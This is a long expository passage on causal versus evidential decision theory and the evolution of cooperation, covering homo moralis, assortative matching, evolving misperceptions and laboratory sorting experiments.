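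With other payoffs the gain from switching depends on who switches. *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* works this out by imagining an experiment that changes one randomly chosen individual's type and holds its partner fixed. Take the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 at α = 0.4, where the population settles at one third cooperators and everyone averages 1.80. A randomly chosen defector would lose 1.2 on average by switching to cooperation, and a randomly chosen cooperator would gain 1.6 by switching to defection. The population is at a stable equilibrium, yet every cooperator in it would do better to defect. (The cost that the regression version of Hamilton's rule assigns to cooperation here, 1.43, is neither of these numbers.)

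The two theories give different recommendations when a choice reveals a disposition that the player shares with its partner. Suppose that upbringing leads some people to cooperate and others to defect, that people with similar upbringings tend to meet, and that players do not know which disposition they have. A player who cooperates then learns that its partner probably cooperates too. Under the evidential theory, the player should cooperate, because its expected payoff is 0.8 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting. Under the causal theory, the player should compare payoffs within each row and defect, because defecting yields 1 more in both. For example, a player who thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being in the upper row expects −0.4 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting.

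### Knowing one's own inclination

In this last case, a player's choice may give it no further evidence about its partner once it has noticed its own inclinations. A disposition presumably works through inclinations that a player can notice before it acts. Suppose a player notices that it is inclined to cooperate, and its choice then adds no evidence about its partner. It has a 60 per cent chance of a cooperating partner whatever it does, so it expects 0.8 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. A player that notices an inclination to defect should also defect. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, because the player is supposed to feel the disposition as a "tickle". It defends the evidential theory by showing that the theory agrees with the causal one in many such cases.

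The argument fails if people also respond to their inclinations in the same way. If two players feel the same inclination to cooperate, have the same doubts about it, and resolve those doubts in the same way, each one's final decision is still evidence about the other's. An evidential player should base its choice on the correlation that remains after it accounts for everything it knows about itself. The threshold for cooperation is 1/3, so the player should still cooperate if noticing its inclination lowers ω from 0.5 to 0.4, but should defect if ω drops to 0.3.

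A value of ω taken from observed behaviour may also not apply to a player who reasons at length about evidence and causes. The figures of 60 and 10 per cent describe people who acted on their dispositions, perhaps without much thought. Such a player may not be typical of that group, and their decision may be weak evidence of what the others do. The figures would also change if everyone applied the tickle defence. If all 200 cooperators noticed their inclination and defected, no cooperating partners would be left to exploit.

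The correlation between partners therefore holds when a lineage's type changes before matching, but not when a single player changes its choice afterwards. When a player deliberates, the correlation holds only to the extent that the partner reasons similarly.

### Twins

The evidential case for cooperating is strongest when both players deliberate in exactly the same way. The main example in *Can you control the past?* is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a deterministic program that receive identical inputs. Noticing its own inclination doesn't help either copy, since the other has the same inclination. In the donation game, the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get nothing. A pair that follows the causal theory defects and gets nothing, which seems to count against a theory meant to tell agents how to get what they want. The essay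 concludes that one can in some sense "control" events with which one has no causal interaction.

A causal theorist can accept that cooperating twins end up with higher payoffs and still deny that cooperating was the better choice. Each of them had a partner who was going to cooperate, and defecting against such a partner yields 3. The defecting twins were unlucky in their partners. An evidential theorist will answer that no twin could ever have obtained the 3, so it is strange to say that a twin gave it up. The causal theorist replies that the 3 was out of reach because of how the twins were built, and that neither twin's choice affected the other's.

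I don't think either side can persuade the other at this point, because they disagree about which comparison a choice should be based on.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment finds that neither causal nor evidential decision theory gets every case right. Newcomb's problem and similar cases support the causal theory, while examples by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support the evidential one.

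*A Case for Cooperation* extends the argument from twins to ordinary people. Two prisoners may share values, experiences and information, and they face the same payoffs, so their decisions have common causes. The essay also reports an objection from economists that a player who revises its view of its partner to fit its own choice is failing to keep belief and decision separate, much like a wishful thinker. This objection is fair against a player who picks a high ω because it promises a better outcome, but less so against one who has good evidence of a correlation.

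The step from twins to ordinary people is also weak because common causes may not produce enough correlation. They make some correlation likely, but with b = 3 and c = 1, a player has reason to cooperate only if the correlation exceeds one third after accounting for what the player knows about itself. The essay also suggests that rational players with identical payoffs must choose alike. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they will cooperate, since two causal decision theorists would choose alike and both defect.

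### Changing the goal instead of the belief

The evolution of cooperation may not show that evidential reasoning works. Okasha and Martens examine a related idea, which Elliott Sober called the heuristic of personification: a trait evolves if and only if a rational individual trying to maximise its fitness would choose it. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. If players care only about their own payoff, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the donation game. But cooperation evolves when α > c/b, so the heuristic fails.

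Okasha and Martens repair it by changing each player's goal to maximising its own payoff plus r times its partner's, where r is relatedness, measured as α. In the donation game, cooperating then lowers a player's utility by c and raises it by rb, so the players cooperate exactly when cooperation evolves. The repair doesn't work when payoffs aren't additive. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and r = 0.4, such players would cooperate 43 per cent of the time in equilibrium, whereas the evolving population settles at 33 per cent.

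Skyrms gives a more drastic example, a game between clones with T, R, P, S = 7, 3, 2, 1. Adding the partner's whole payoff gives 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 8 to each player when they differ, which suggests a mixture of cooperators and defectors. But clones meet only their own type, so cooperators earn 3, defectors earn 2, and cooperators take over. (The mixture does mean something if clones can randomise independently. A line that cooperated two thirds of the time would average 3.33.)

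A different goal, that of *homo moralis*, works in both kinds of game. It puts weight r on the payoff a player would get if its partner did the same. Players with this goal are in effect playing the changed game that represents the two-pool model, so with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and r = 0.4 the equilibrium is one third cooperation, which is correct.

Such players make the same choices as selfish evidential players with ω = r, but they do so by playing ordinary best replies. We therefore can't tell from evolved cooperation which theory of choice is correct, since either one predicts it when combined with suitable goals. Okasha and Martens also limit their result to simple inheritance, pairs and a constant r, and they note that other utility functions would fit equally well. Paternotte (2020) critically compares their approach with a rival derived from Hamilton's rule.

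Martens (2019), in *Hamilton meets causal decision theory*, examines the causes behind Hamilton's rule. Biologists calculate fitness in two mathematically equivalent ways. The direct fitness method counts the help an individual receives, and the inclusive fitness method counts the help it gives, weighted by relatedness. In the population of 1,000 with an index of 0.5, the direct method shows that a cooperator receives 1.5 more help than a defector and loses 1 by helping, a net gain of 0.5. Under the inclusive method, the cooperator gives 3 in help, weighted by one half, and loses 1, which also gives a net gain of 0.5.

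Most biologists regard these as two descriptions of one causal process. Martens argues that the direct fitness method is ambiguous about causes, and that only inclusive fitness separates them properly, much as causal decision theory does. The example suggests why, since the cooperator's own act causes the 3 it gives away, while the extra 1.5 it receives comes from its partners. *The inclusive fitness controversy* draws a similar line between Hamilton's rule, a statistical result about populations, and inclusive fitness, a causal property of an individual.

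On this reading, a causal theorist can recommend helping a sibling when rb > c, but the reason is that helping benefits the sibling. A player who doesn't care about its sibling has no such reason to help, no matter how high the index is.

### When similarity has a real effect

The two theories agree if a player's choice does affect its partner's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* models this with players who each submit a policy to act for them. Each policy is defined by a threshold, and cooperates if the difference it observes between the two policies' thresholds is no larger than its own threshold. The observed difference is the true difference plus a random error between 0 and 1.

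In the paper's main example, the payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its policy defects 20 per cent of the time, which raises that player's payoff by 0.2. But the other policy observes the difference and defects 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the first player's payoff by 0.3. The first player ends up worse off, so full cooperation is an equilibrium, as it is whenever b is at least twice c.

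A causal theorist can accept this, because the players choose their policies before the policies observe each other. This choice resembles mutation, which comes before matching. The paper adopts the designer's point of view partly to avoid the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Cooperation is still not guaranteed, because thresholds of zero or below give an equilibrium in which both players always defect. Neural networks that learned by repeatedly adapting to each other generally reached that equilibrium. When the networks first learned to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation.

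People seem to distinguish somewhat between influence and mere correlation. In *Causality in Solving Economic Problems*, Robinson, Sloman and colleagues (2010) gave about 110 students imaginary business decisions in which a competitor's choice had matched theirs 90 per cent of the time. In one, two banks each chose between buying dollars and buying euros. If both bought dollars, each made $1 billion, and if both bought euros, each made $100 million. If they chose differently, the bank that bought euros made $1.2 billion and the other made $50 million. On the evidential theory, the expected payoff is $905 million from buying dollars and $210 million from buying euros, whatever explains the matching.

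The students picked the option corresponding to defection 51 per cent of the time when the explanation was that the competitor waited to see their choice, and 64 per cent of the time when it was that both sides relied on the same economic data. This modest shift is in the direction the causal theory recommends. But about half defected in the first case, where both theories favour cooperating, and over a third cooperated in the second, where only the evidential theory does.

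The gap was much wider in two problems that left the matching unexplained. Students whose written reasons assumed that they could influence the competitor defected 12 per cent of the time in one problem and 4 per cent in the other. Those who assumed a common cause defected 94 and 82 per cent of the time. However, the students wrote their reasons after choosing, so some may have settled on a causal explanation that suited their choice.

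## Which beliefs and moral preferences selection favours

Whether a belief about matching spreads depends on how people who hold it behave, and on what they and the people they meet earn as a result. Whether the belief is a good reason to cooperate makes no difference to selection. We can therefore treat the believed index ω as an inherited trait, like a strategy, and ask which value spreads.

### When the true belief wins

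Suppose each player chooses how much effort e to put into helping its partner. This effort lowers the player's payoff by e²/2 and raises the partner's by be. A player with belief ω thinks its partner will match its effort with probability ω and will otherwise choose an effort independent of the player's. The player therefore expects its effort to bring back ωbe, and it maximises ωbe − e²/2 by choosing e = ωb.

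The true index α here measures how much more likely people are to meet someone with their own belief. If nearly everyone gives e and a few mutants give f, a mutant earns on average

αbf + (1 − α)be − f²/2.

This is largest at f = αb. Mutants can't beat residents who already give αb, and they can beat residents who give anything else. Since a player gives ωb, selection favours ω = α. With b = 3 and α = 0.25 the numbers are:

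| Residents' belief ω | Effort | Payoff if everyone has this belief | Lead of a rare mutant with ω = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.50 | 2.53 |

Of any two beliefs, the one closer to the true value, α, gives its holders higher earnings, however common each belief is. An overestimate reduces earnings as much as an underestimate of the same size. But everyone would earn more than twice as much if they all wrongly believed that partners always match their effort than if they all held the true belief.

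### When errors cost nothing

Errors matter much less in the donation game, because a player can only help or not help. With b = 3 and c = 1, the choice depends only on whether ω is above or below 1/3. If α is 0.25, selection favours defection. Players with ω = 0, 0.25 and 0.32 all defect and earn the same, so selection doesn't favour any of them over the others. If α is 0.5, a player who believes matching is perfect earns exactly as much as one who knows the truth.

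Wrong beliefs can persist in this game as long as they fall on the same side of c/b as α. This is less likely if people face many donation games with different costs. Suppose c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and b. A player with ω = 0.5 in a population with α = 0.25 then helps when c is between 0.25b and 0.5b, even though helping lowers the player's expected payoff in those games. A wrong belief reduces a player's payoff by an average of b(ω − α)²/2 per encounter, so selection again favours ω = α.

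### *Homo moralis*

Alger and Weibull proved a much more general result, but about preferences instead of beliefs. In their model people do what they most prefer, while their payoffs decide how many descendants or imitators they have. Their preferences can take almost any form. People may be selfish, altruistic, averse to inequality or committed to a single action. The type that lasts is *homo moralis*, whose utility from playing x against y is

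(1 − κ)U(x, y) + κU(x, x).

The first term contains the player's actual payoff. The second contains the payoff the player would get if its partner used the same strategy as it does, which Alger and Weibull link to Kant's rule of acting only on maxims one could will as universal law. The weight κ is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the player is the selfish *homo oeconomicus* of standard economics, and at κ = 1 it is *homo kantiensis*, which ignores what its partner does.

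In the effort example, *homo moralis* contributes κb. When players also benefit from their own contributions, even a selfish player contributes. For example, if a player's payoff is ln(1 + x + y) − x²/2, where x is its own contribution and y is the other player's, the equilibrium contribution rises from 0.50 at κ = 0 to 0.65 at κ = 0.5 and 0.78 at κ = 1, the level that is best for the pair.

The main theorem is that selection favours κ = α. To see why, suppose residents play x and a very rare mutant type plays y. Residents almost never meet mutants, so they earn U(x, x). A mutant meets another mutant with probability α and a resident otherwise, so it earns

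(1 − α)U(y, x) + αU(y, y).

This expression is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ = α. Residents with that degree of morality already play the strategy that maximises it, so a mutant can at best equal them. Alger and Weibull describe this as preempting mutants. If residents play a strategy that does not maximise the expression, another strategy earns more against them, and a mutant committed to it can invade.

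Several conditions turn this idea into a theorem:

- Preferences are private. Each person knows how common the types are among those it meets, but not which type its partner is.
- *Homo moralis* with κ = α has only one best reply to its own equilibrium strategy, so a mutant who plays something else does strictly worse.
- Payoffs and utilities are continuous, so an advantage over vanishingly rare mutants carries over to mutants who are merely rare.
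- For the instability half, every strategy has some possible type committed to it, and the resident type has a single equilibrium strategy.

Privacy matters because a visible preference can benefit its holder by changing how others behave. For example, when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a manager rewarded for sales as well as profits can earn higher profits if rival managers know about the contract. Private preferences can't have this effect. Earlier work had found that selection favours selfishness when preferences are private and matching is random, which agrees with the theorem at α = 0. At any positive α, selfishness is unstable in a large class of games where a player's payoff depends on what its partner does.

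The theorem identifies stable behaviour but not the motive behind it. In the effort example, an altruist who values its partner's payoff at α times its own also gives αb, as do a selfish player with ω = α and someone born to give that amount. None of these types can displace the others because they behave identically, and Alger and Weibull exclude such types from the stability claim. Alger and Weibull (2016) extended the result from pairs to groups of any finite size.

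### Why κ is a preference

*Homo moralis* makes the same choices as a selfish player with ω = κ, because both value a strategy by the same formula. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) nonetheless calls κ "a preference parameter, not a belief". The paper's moral consumer ranks her options by imagining what would happen if each other consumer switched to her strategy with probability κ, but she does not expect anyone to do so.

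The distinction between the belief and the moral preference matters once people can learn. In the effort example with α = 0.25, everyone ends up giving 0.75. A player who experimented with other amounts would find that its partners still gave 0.75, because the index describes which types meet, not how partners respond. A player who believed that ω measured the effect of its own choice on its partner's would have to give up that belief, and would then stop helping. *Homo moralis* already expects its partner to give 0.75 whatever it does, so the experiment gives it no reason to change.

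Fosgerau and Weibull apply such a preference to a good whose purchase causes environmental damage z. The whole population shares the damage, so a selfish buyer in a large population ignores it. A moral consumer buys only if the good is worth more to her than its price plus κ times the damage. If z is 10 and everyone has κ = 0.3, buyers act as if they already faced a charge of 3, so the best tax is 7.

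That answer assumes consumers know the damage but don't know that the government returns the tax revenue to them. If they know about the refund, they weigh the damage minus the revenue. At a tax of 10, the revenue equals the damage, so moral consumers behave like selfish ones, and 10 is the best tax. The refund changes what they imagine would happen if everyone bought, while their κ stays the same. Someone who simply felt good about not buying would have no reason to respond to the refund.

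### Moralists, altruists and people who randomise

When people randomise, "if my partner did the same" can mean either that the partner takes the same action or that the partner chooses the same probabilities and then randomises separately.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and α = 0.4, a population of fixed cooperators and defectors settles at one third cooperators, with both types earning 1.80. A mutant who cooperates half the time would earn 1.90. When two such mutants meet, often one cooperates while the other defects, and the pair then earns 5 in total. That is more than the average of 4 for a pair of cooperators, who earn 6, and a pair of defectors, who earn 2. If people can randomise, the stable outcome is for everyone to cooperate three sevenths of the time (about 43 per cent) and earn 2.10.

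*Homo moralis* with κ = 0.4 reaches 43 per cent cooperation if "the same" means the same odds of cooperating, and one third if it means the same action. The altruists who reached 43 per cent in the earlier comparison therefore cooperate too much only if nobody in the evolving population can randomise.

Alger and Weibull use the same-odds meaning when they analyse the prisoner's dilemma. In games where people choose an amount, however, their equilibria do not allow randomising between amounts. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample in a game of this kind, where the larger of two efforts contributes disproportionately to the shared benefit. With α = 0.5, *homo moralis* gives 1.5 and earns 3.75. A mutant that randomises evenly between 1.45 and 1.55 earns about 3.7512, because partners with unequal efforts produce slightly more.

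The lead is tiny, but it makes the theorem false as stated. Akdeniz and colleagues fix the theorem by restricting which mutants can appear. They also show that, if mixed equilibria are allowed, any stable preference produces the same behaviour as ordinary altruism with weight α.

They also doubt that assortment and private preferences explain why humans in particular have morality. Human populations are not unusual in how often relatives interact, although culture may provide other kinds of assortment. People also behave morally towards complete strangers. And because people are better than other animals at working out what others want, human preferences are less private.

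### Can selfish and moral people coexist?

Alger and Weibull test populations in which nearly everyone has the same preference, though real people's preferences vary. In *A Heterogeneous Evolutionarily Stable Population of Moral and Selfish Individuals*, Ayoubi and Thurm ask whether *homo oeconomicus* and *homo kantiensis* could coexist in one population. In a prisoner's dilemma, *homo oeconomicus* always defects and *homo kantiensis* always cooperates.

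They call a mixture of two types stable if both types earn the same and both earn more than any rare newcomer, not counting newcomers who behave exactly like one of them. With a constant α, they prove that a stable mixture exists only if R + P > S + T and α lies between the two thresholds for cooperation. In their example, T = 4.5, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0 and α = 0.2. When half the population is moral, both types earn 2.4, while a newcomer who cooperates half the time earns 2.375.

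I don't think this mixture would last. With these payoffs, which type takes over depends on the starting share, as it does for fixed cooperators and defectors. If 60 per cent of the population were moral, for example, moral types would earn 2.72 and selfish types 2.68. Ayoubi and Thurm's definition tests the mixture against newcomers but not against a shift between the two resident types. They acknowledge that testing for such a shift would require a model of the dynamics.

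If T is raised to 6, an even mixture at α = 1/3 recovers from such shifts but no longer resists newcomers who randomise. Both types earn 2.67, while a newcomer who cooperates half the time earns 2.75. In general, the mixture recovers from shifts only if S + T is greater than R + P, and resists randomising newcomers only if S + T is less than R + P, so no mixture of these two types can do both while α stays constant.

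If α changes with the composition of the population, a mixture can pass both tests. Ayoubi and Thurm let α fall from 0.32 when moral types are rare to 0.08 when nearly everyone is moral. With payoffs 5, 4, 1, 0, the population then settles at about 29 per cent moral types, each with a moral partner 47 per cent of the time. Newcomers fail if they meet their own kind less often than that. But this result assumes that newcomers otherwise meet only selfish residents, an assumption Ayoubi and Thurm chose because it makes stability more likely.

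### When matching itself can change

The result κ = α takes α as given. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, points out that a tendency to meet one's own type probably has genetic and cultural causes, so it can evolve too. The result then fails. Newton finds that behaviour is unstable if it is inefficient or not a Nash equilibrium.

In the effort example with b = 3 and α = 0.25, residents give 0.75 and earn 1.97. Mutants who met only each other and gave 3 would earn 4.5. But if everyone gave 3, a mutant who met residents at random and gave nothing would earn 9. Only an effort of 3 is efficient and only an effort of 0 is a Nash equilibrium, so no effort passes both of Newton's tests.

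According to Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2025), Newton also showed that a Kantian preference can survive if it comes with a tendency to match with its own type. Presumably this keeps exploiters away.

Wang and Wu let people choose their partners. A set of pairs is stable if each pair plays an equilibrium and no two people in different pairs could agree on a way to play together that both would prefer. Their model also lets people care about their partner's type, which Alger and Weibull's utility functions do not allow.

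When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, a type is stable if its members want the highest total payoff for the pair and get some extra satisfaction from a partner of their own type. That extra satisfaction leads them to match with each other, and wanting the highest total payoff makes them cooperate. In the effort example, they would all give 3.

When preferences are private, a mild liking for one's own type may no longer be enough. People with this liking still care how a partner of another type would behave, so they may stay in a bad match for fear of getting a worse one. Wang and Wu find that the stable type must be parochial, getting no satisfaction from a partner of another type. A parochial person therefore loses nothing by leaving such a partner, and the offers people accept reveal their types. A parochial type that is otherwise selfish is stable only if every Nash equilibrium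 of the game is efficient, and no prisoner's dilemma meets this condition.

When people choose their partners, the morality that selection favours no longer depends on an externally set α, because the stable type creates its own assortment. This result requires that people lose no payoff by changing partners and that they keep the agreements that bring them together. In Sobkowicz's simulations, signalling and vigilance reduced payoffs, and cooperators sometimes lost the ability to avoid defectors.

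### A simulation of evolving misperceptions

Kaznatcheev and colleagues let two kinds of error compete in simulations. Each of 500 players had three neighbours on a random network and played a donation game with each every round. A random tenth of the players then died, and their neighbours' offspring took their places under the death-birth rule. A player had about 30 encounters in its life.

Each player inherited a perception of the game's payoffs, which could be wrong, and either the Bayesian or the quasi-magical learning rule described earlier. Players acted on their perceived payoffs and learned probabilities, but their reproduction depended on the true payoffs. Perceptions changed only through small mutations between generations.

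When each agent has three neighbours, the death-birth condition for cooperation is that b/c exceeds three. Kaznatcheev and colleagues ran ten simulations with b/c at about 4.3 and ten with b/c at about 2.1.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | How players came to see the game | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| About 4.3 | Most saw a game in which only cooperation made sense, and none saw the true prisoner's dilemma | Mostly cooperation |
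| About 2.1 | Most saw roughly the true prisoner's dilemma | Far less cooperation |

Any cooperator in the first setting could have temporarily earned more by seeing the payoffs correctly and exploiting its neighbours. But its offspring would have lived next to each other, and defectors do badly next to other defectors. Selection therefore kept the misperception only where clustered cooperators do well.

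In further runs, players knew the true payoffs and only the learning rule evolved. Quasi-magical thinking also led to a good deal of cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was high, but significantly less than misperceived payoffs did. When perceptions of payoffs evolved and everyone used Bayesian learning, cooperation survived at lower b/c than theory predicts. When perceptions and learning rules evolved together, the switch from cooperation to defection came closest to the predicted ratio.

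The learning rule suggests one reason why quasi-magical thinking did worse. Newborns begin with the same estimate for both actions, so a newborn who knows the true payoffs defects. If its neighbours all cooperate, a quasi-magical newborn records one real cooperator and one imaginary defector for each encounter, so its estimate for defection stays at one half. It keeps defecting until it cooperates by mistake, which players do 10 per cent of the time. At b/c of about 4.3, one such mistake turns it into a cooperator, but by then it has spent on average about a third of its life exploiting its neighbours. A player born misperceiving the payoffs can cooperate from the start.

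### Learning within a wrong model

Players in the simulation could learn how partners behave but could not revise their view of the payoffs. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies people who do revise it but consider only a limited set of explanations, all of which may be wrong. They adopt whichever explanation best fits their experience and act on it. They can see which group a partner belongs to, and they meet according to the two-pool model.

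If each group has only one fixed view of the game, a rare mutant's average payoff is α times its payoff with other mutants plus 1 − α times its payoff with residents. This average changes linearly with α, so if mutants do no better than residents when α = 0 and when α = 1, they do no better at any value in between.

This rule can fail when players learn. In He and Libgober's example, players choose one of three actions and may win a prize worth 1. Residents understand the game and always choose action 1, which is best whatever a partner does, so they win 25 per cent of the time. Mutants consider two wrong explanations, an optimistic one and a pessimistic one. They choose action 2 against residents under either one.

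| Meeting | Mutant's true chance of winning | Optimistic explanation | Pessimistic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant plays 2, resident plays 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Two mutants both play 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Mutants who accept the optimistic explanation also choose action 2 with each other, and then win 40 per cent of the time. Their average chance of winning is 0.20 + 0.20α, which is higher than the residents' 0.25 if α is above 0.25.

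But they accept it only if it fits their experience. Meetings with residents support the optimistic explanation, while meetings between mutants support the pessimistic one, since 0.40 is statistically closer to 0.10 than to 0.80. Overall, the optimistic explanation fits better only when α is below about 0.56. At α = 1, mutants meet only each other, become pessimistic, choose action 3 and win 20 per cent of the time. Residents are therefore stable at α = 0 and α = 1, but mutants can invade at any α between 0.25 and about 0.56.

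The mutants must meet residents often enough to keep the belief that makes them cooperate with each other. If they become common, these meetings become too rare. At α = 0.5, the mutants do better than residents only while they make up less than about 13 per cent of the population.

Some wrong theories do well only when they are common, even under random matching. In another of He and Libgober's examples, two partners each invest 1 or 2 units. Each unit returns its investor the total the two have invested, and investing 2 costs an extra 5.5. The result is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2.5, 2 and 0.5, in which investing 2 is cooperating. People with the wrong theory think each unit returns k times the total, minus 6, and estimate k from what they see.

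When players who misunderstand the game are rare, they mostly meet people who invest 1. They invest 2, see a return of 3 and conclude that k is 3. Investing 2 still looks worthwhile at that value, so they keep doing it and earn 0.5, while residents earn 2. When they are common, they invest 2 with each other, see a return of 4 and conclude that k is 2.5. They then invest 2 with their own group but 1 with anyone who invests 1. They earn 2.5 with each other, while a newcomer who understands the game earns 2.

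The example depends on people recognising which group a partner belongs to, since the newcomer would otherwise have earned 3. But their theory contains no preference for their own group. They treat outsiders differently because they think a large investment is worthwhile only if the partner makes one too.

### Errors that cancel

A wrong belief can also survive because another trait corrects for it. In *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (Pin and Rozzi, 2026), each person's payoff depends only on how close their effort is to a best level, which differs between groups. Some people are wrong about their own best level. They also feel pressure to conform, so they choose a weighted average of the level they believe is best and the average effort of their peers.

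Suppose the best effort is 10 in one group and 12 in another, but misinformed members of the first group believe it is 5 and those of the second believe it is 15. If half of each person's contacts are in their own group and everyone else chooses the best effort for their group, peers' effort averages 11. Misinformed members of the first group then choose 10 if they put a weight of 5/6 on their peers, and those of the second choose 12 if that weight is 3/4. These weights are evolutionarily stable. People who know their own best effort do best with no peer pressure.

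People don't have to discover the error, because their effort is already at its best level and the payoffs they see are consistent with their beliefs. The correction works only when the true level lies between the wrong belief and the peers' average.

Assortment matters in a different way here, because people tend to meet others with the same best effort, whatever their preferences. This makes peers a better guide. If 80 per cent of contacts are within the group, the stable weights rise to about 0.93 and 0.88. Pin and Rozzi show that more assortment always raises the stable weights when everyone chooses the best effort, but may lower them when some people don't.

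Enjoyment of helping could similarly correct for a wrong belief about matching, and so protect that belief from selection. Suppose players in the first effort example also value each unit of effort at g for its own sake. They give ωb + g, while selection favours αb. With b = 3 and α = 0.25, a player with the true belief (ω = 0.25) and no enjoyment of helping (g = 0) gives 0.75. A player who believes there is no link between its own effort and its partner's (ω = 0) also gives 0.75 if g = 0.75. Selection can favour one of these players over the other only if b varies from one encounter to the next.

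## Experiments on matched partners and perceived similarity

In a laboratory, researchers can set the matching rule and decide how much to tell participants about it. This helps separate two reasons cooperation might rise under assortative matching. The rule may bring cooperative people together, or people may cooperate to get better partners.

### Sorting by past choices

In *The rise of cooperation in correlated matching prisoners dilemma* (Yang, Yue and Yu, 2007), groups of 14 people played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds, with new pairs in each round. In the control condition, the computer paired people at random. In another condition, it paired people who had made the same choice in the previous round. In the "weighted history" condition, it gave each person 5 points for cooperating in the previous round, and 3, 2, 1 and 1 points for cooperating in the four rounds before that. It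 then ranked everyone by score and paired neighbours in the ranking.

Yang and colleagues explained the rule in full to subjects and quizzed them on it, so they could see that cooperating now would bring more cooperative partners later. A steady cooperator who defected once would drop from a score of 12 to 7 and need five cooperative rounds to get back to 12.

Yang and Yue (2019), in *Cooperation in an Assortative Matching Prisoners Dilemma Experiment with Pro-Social Dummies*, report cooperation for each group. Under the weighted-history rule, some groups ended up with less cooperation than the control groups and others with much more. They recruited 210 students in Taiwan, with five groups of 14 in each condition, and used the payoffs T, R, P, S = 12, 8, 3, 1. With a constant index of assortativity, cooperators in this game could invade if the index was above 0.29 and keep defectors out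 if it was above 0.44.

| Matching | Cooperation in each group, rounds 6 to 23 (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9, 17.9, 21.4, 21.8, 25.8 | 20.2 |
| Weighted history | 8.3, 13.5, 33.3, 40.5, 40.9 | 27.3 |
| Weighted history with two dummies | 37.7, 42.1, 48.8, 57.1, 61.5 | 49.4 |

With only five groups per condition, the typical level of cooperation was not significantly higher under weighted history than under random matching, but it varied significantly more between groups. Yang and Yue's explanation is that the index of assortativity isn't constant. A lone cooperator has to meet a defector however well the sorting works, so a group needs enough cooperators early on for the sorting to help.

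They therefore added two computer players, or dummies, that cooperated in every round. Subjects knew that each dummy would take the same action in every round, but not which action. Cooperation among the human players rose to nearly half. After the first five rounds both dummies had the top score, so the computer paired them with each other unless a subject had also cooperated five times in a row. The dummies therefore mainly benefited subjects who cooperated steadily.

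This increase came from subjects changing their behaviour. Before the main game, they had played five rounds with random partners and no feedback, and cooperated 36 to 41 per cent of the time in every condition. When dummies were present, subjects who had cooperated in three or fewer of these rounds went on to cooperate more than similar subjects did in the other conditions. Their reasons are less clear, but Yang and Yue think that both the hope of meeting a cooperative dummy and the fear of getting stuck with one that always defected played a part.

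Sorting also changed the correlation between how often people cooperated and how much they earned from negative to positive. It was −0.58 under random matching, 0.78 under weighted history and 0.66 with the dummies. Some of the positive correlation may reflect differences between groups, since everyone tends to earn more in a cooperative group.

Ranking people by contribution can also reward cooperation within a single round. *Near-efficient equilibria in contribution-based competitive grouping* (Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues, 2010) studies a mechanism in which people first choose how much to contribute to a group. The highest contributors then form one group, the next highest another, and so on, and each group divides what it produces equally among its members.

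Suppose 12 people have one unit each, and each group of four doubles its contributions before sharing them. Nobody contributing is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by starting. In another equilibrium, ten people contribute everything and two contribute nothing. Contributors earn 1.8 on average, because they usually end up in a group where everyone contributes. A contributor who stopped would fall into the lowest group and earn 1.5. The two non-contributors earn 2 each, and either one would average only about 1.86 by contributing.

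Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues report that their subjects reliably and precisely reached the high-contribution equilibrium, although it is complicated and requires people to take different roles without discussing it. The incentive to contribute depends on people understanding that their contribution determines which group they join. Even selfish people have a reason to contribute, and causal decision theory recommends it too, because contributing causally affects how people are grouped.

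### Sorting without the incentive

People who don't know that their choices affect the matching can't cooperate in order to get better partners. In *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*, Junikka, Molleman and colleagues (2017) used this to isolate the effect of sorting. Their 240 participants, mostly students, played in groups of four. Each person received 20 points per round and could contribute any number of them. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the four. For each point contributed, the contributor therefore lost half a point and the other three gained 1.5 points in total, so the threshold for the index was 1/3, as in our donation game.

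Subjects first played ten rounds in groups that changed at random. The experimenters then ranked the 16 people in each session by how much they had contributed in these rounds, which they had not told subjects they would do. Subjects then played 15 more rounds in fixed groups. In five sessions the groups were random. In ten others the top four contributors formed one group, the next four another, and so on. The experimenters explained this sorting to subjects in five of those ten sessions but not in the other five.

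With sorting, more cooperative people earned more. When subjects did not know about the sorting, those who had contributed one point more on average in the first stage earned about 1.9 points more per round in the second. In random groups, they earned 0.2 points more, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Sorting did not significantly change overall contributions. The most cooperative people tended to contribute more than similar people in random groups, while the least cooperative tended to contribute less. Contributions declined over time at every rank.

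Telling people about the sorting had no detectable effect. These are the average contributions, out of 20, in the first round after the fixed groups formed:

| Rank in the first stage | Told about the sorting | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17.65 | 15.60 |
| 5–8 | 13.65 | 15.55 |
| 9–12 | 11.65 | 13.30 |
| 13–16 | 10.30 | 9.80 |

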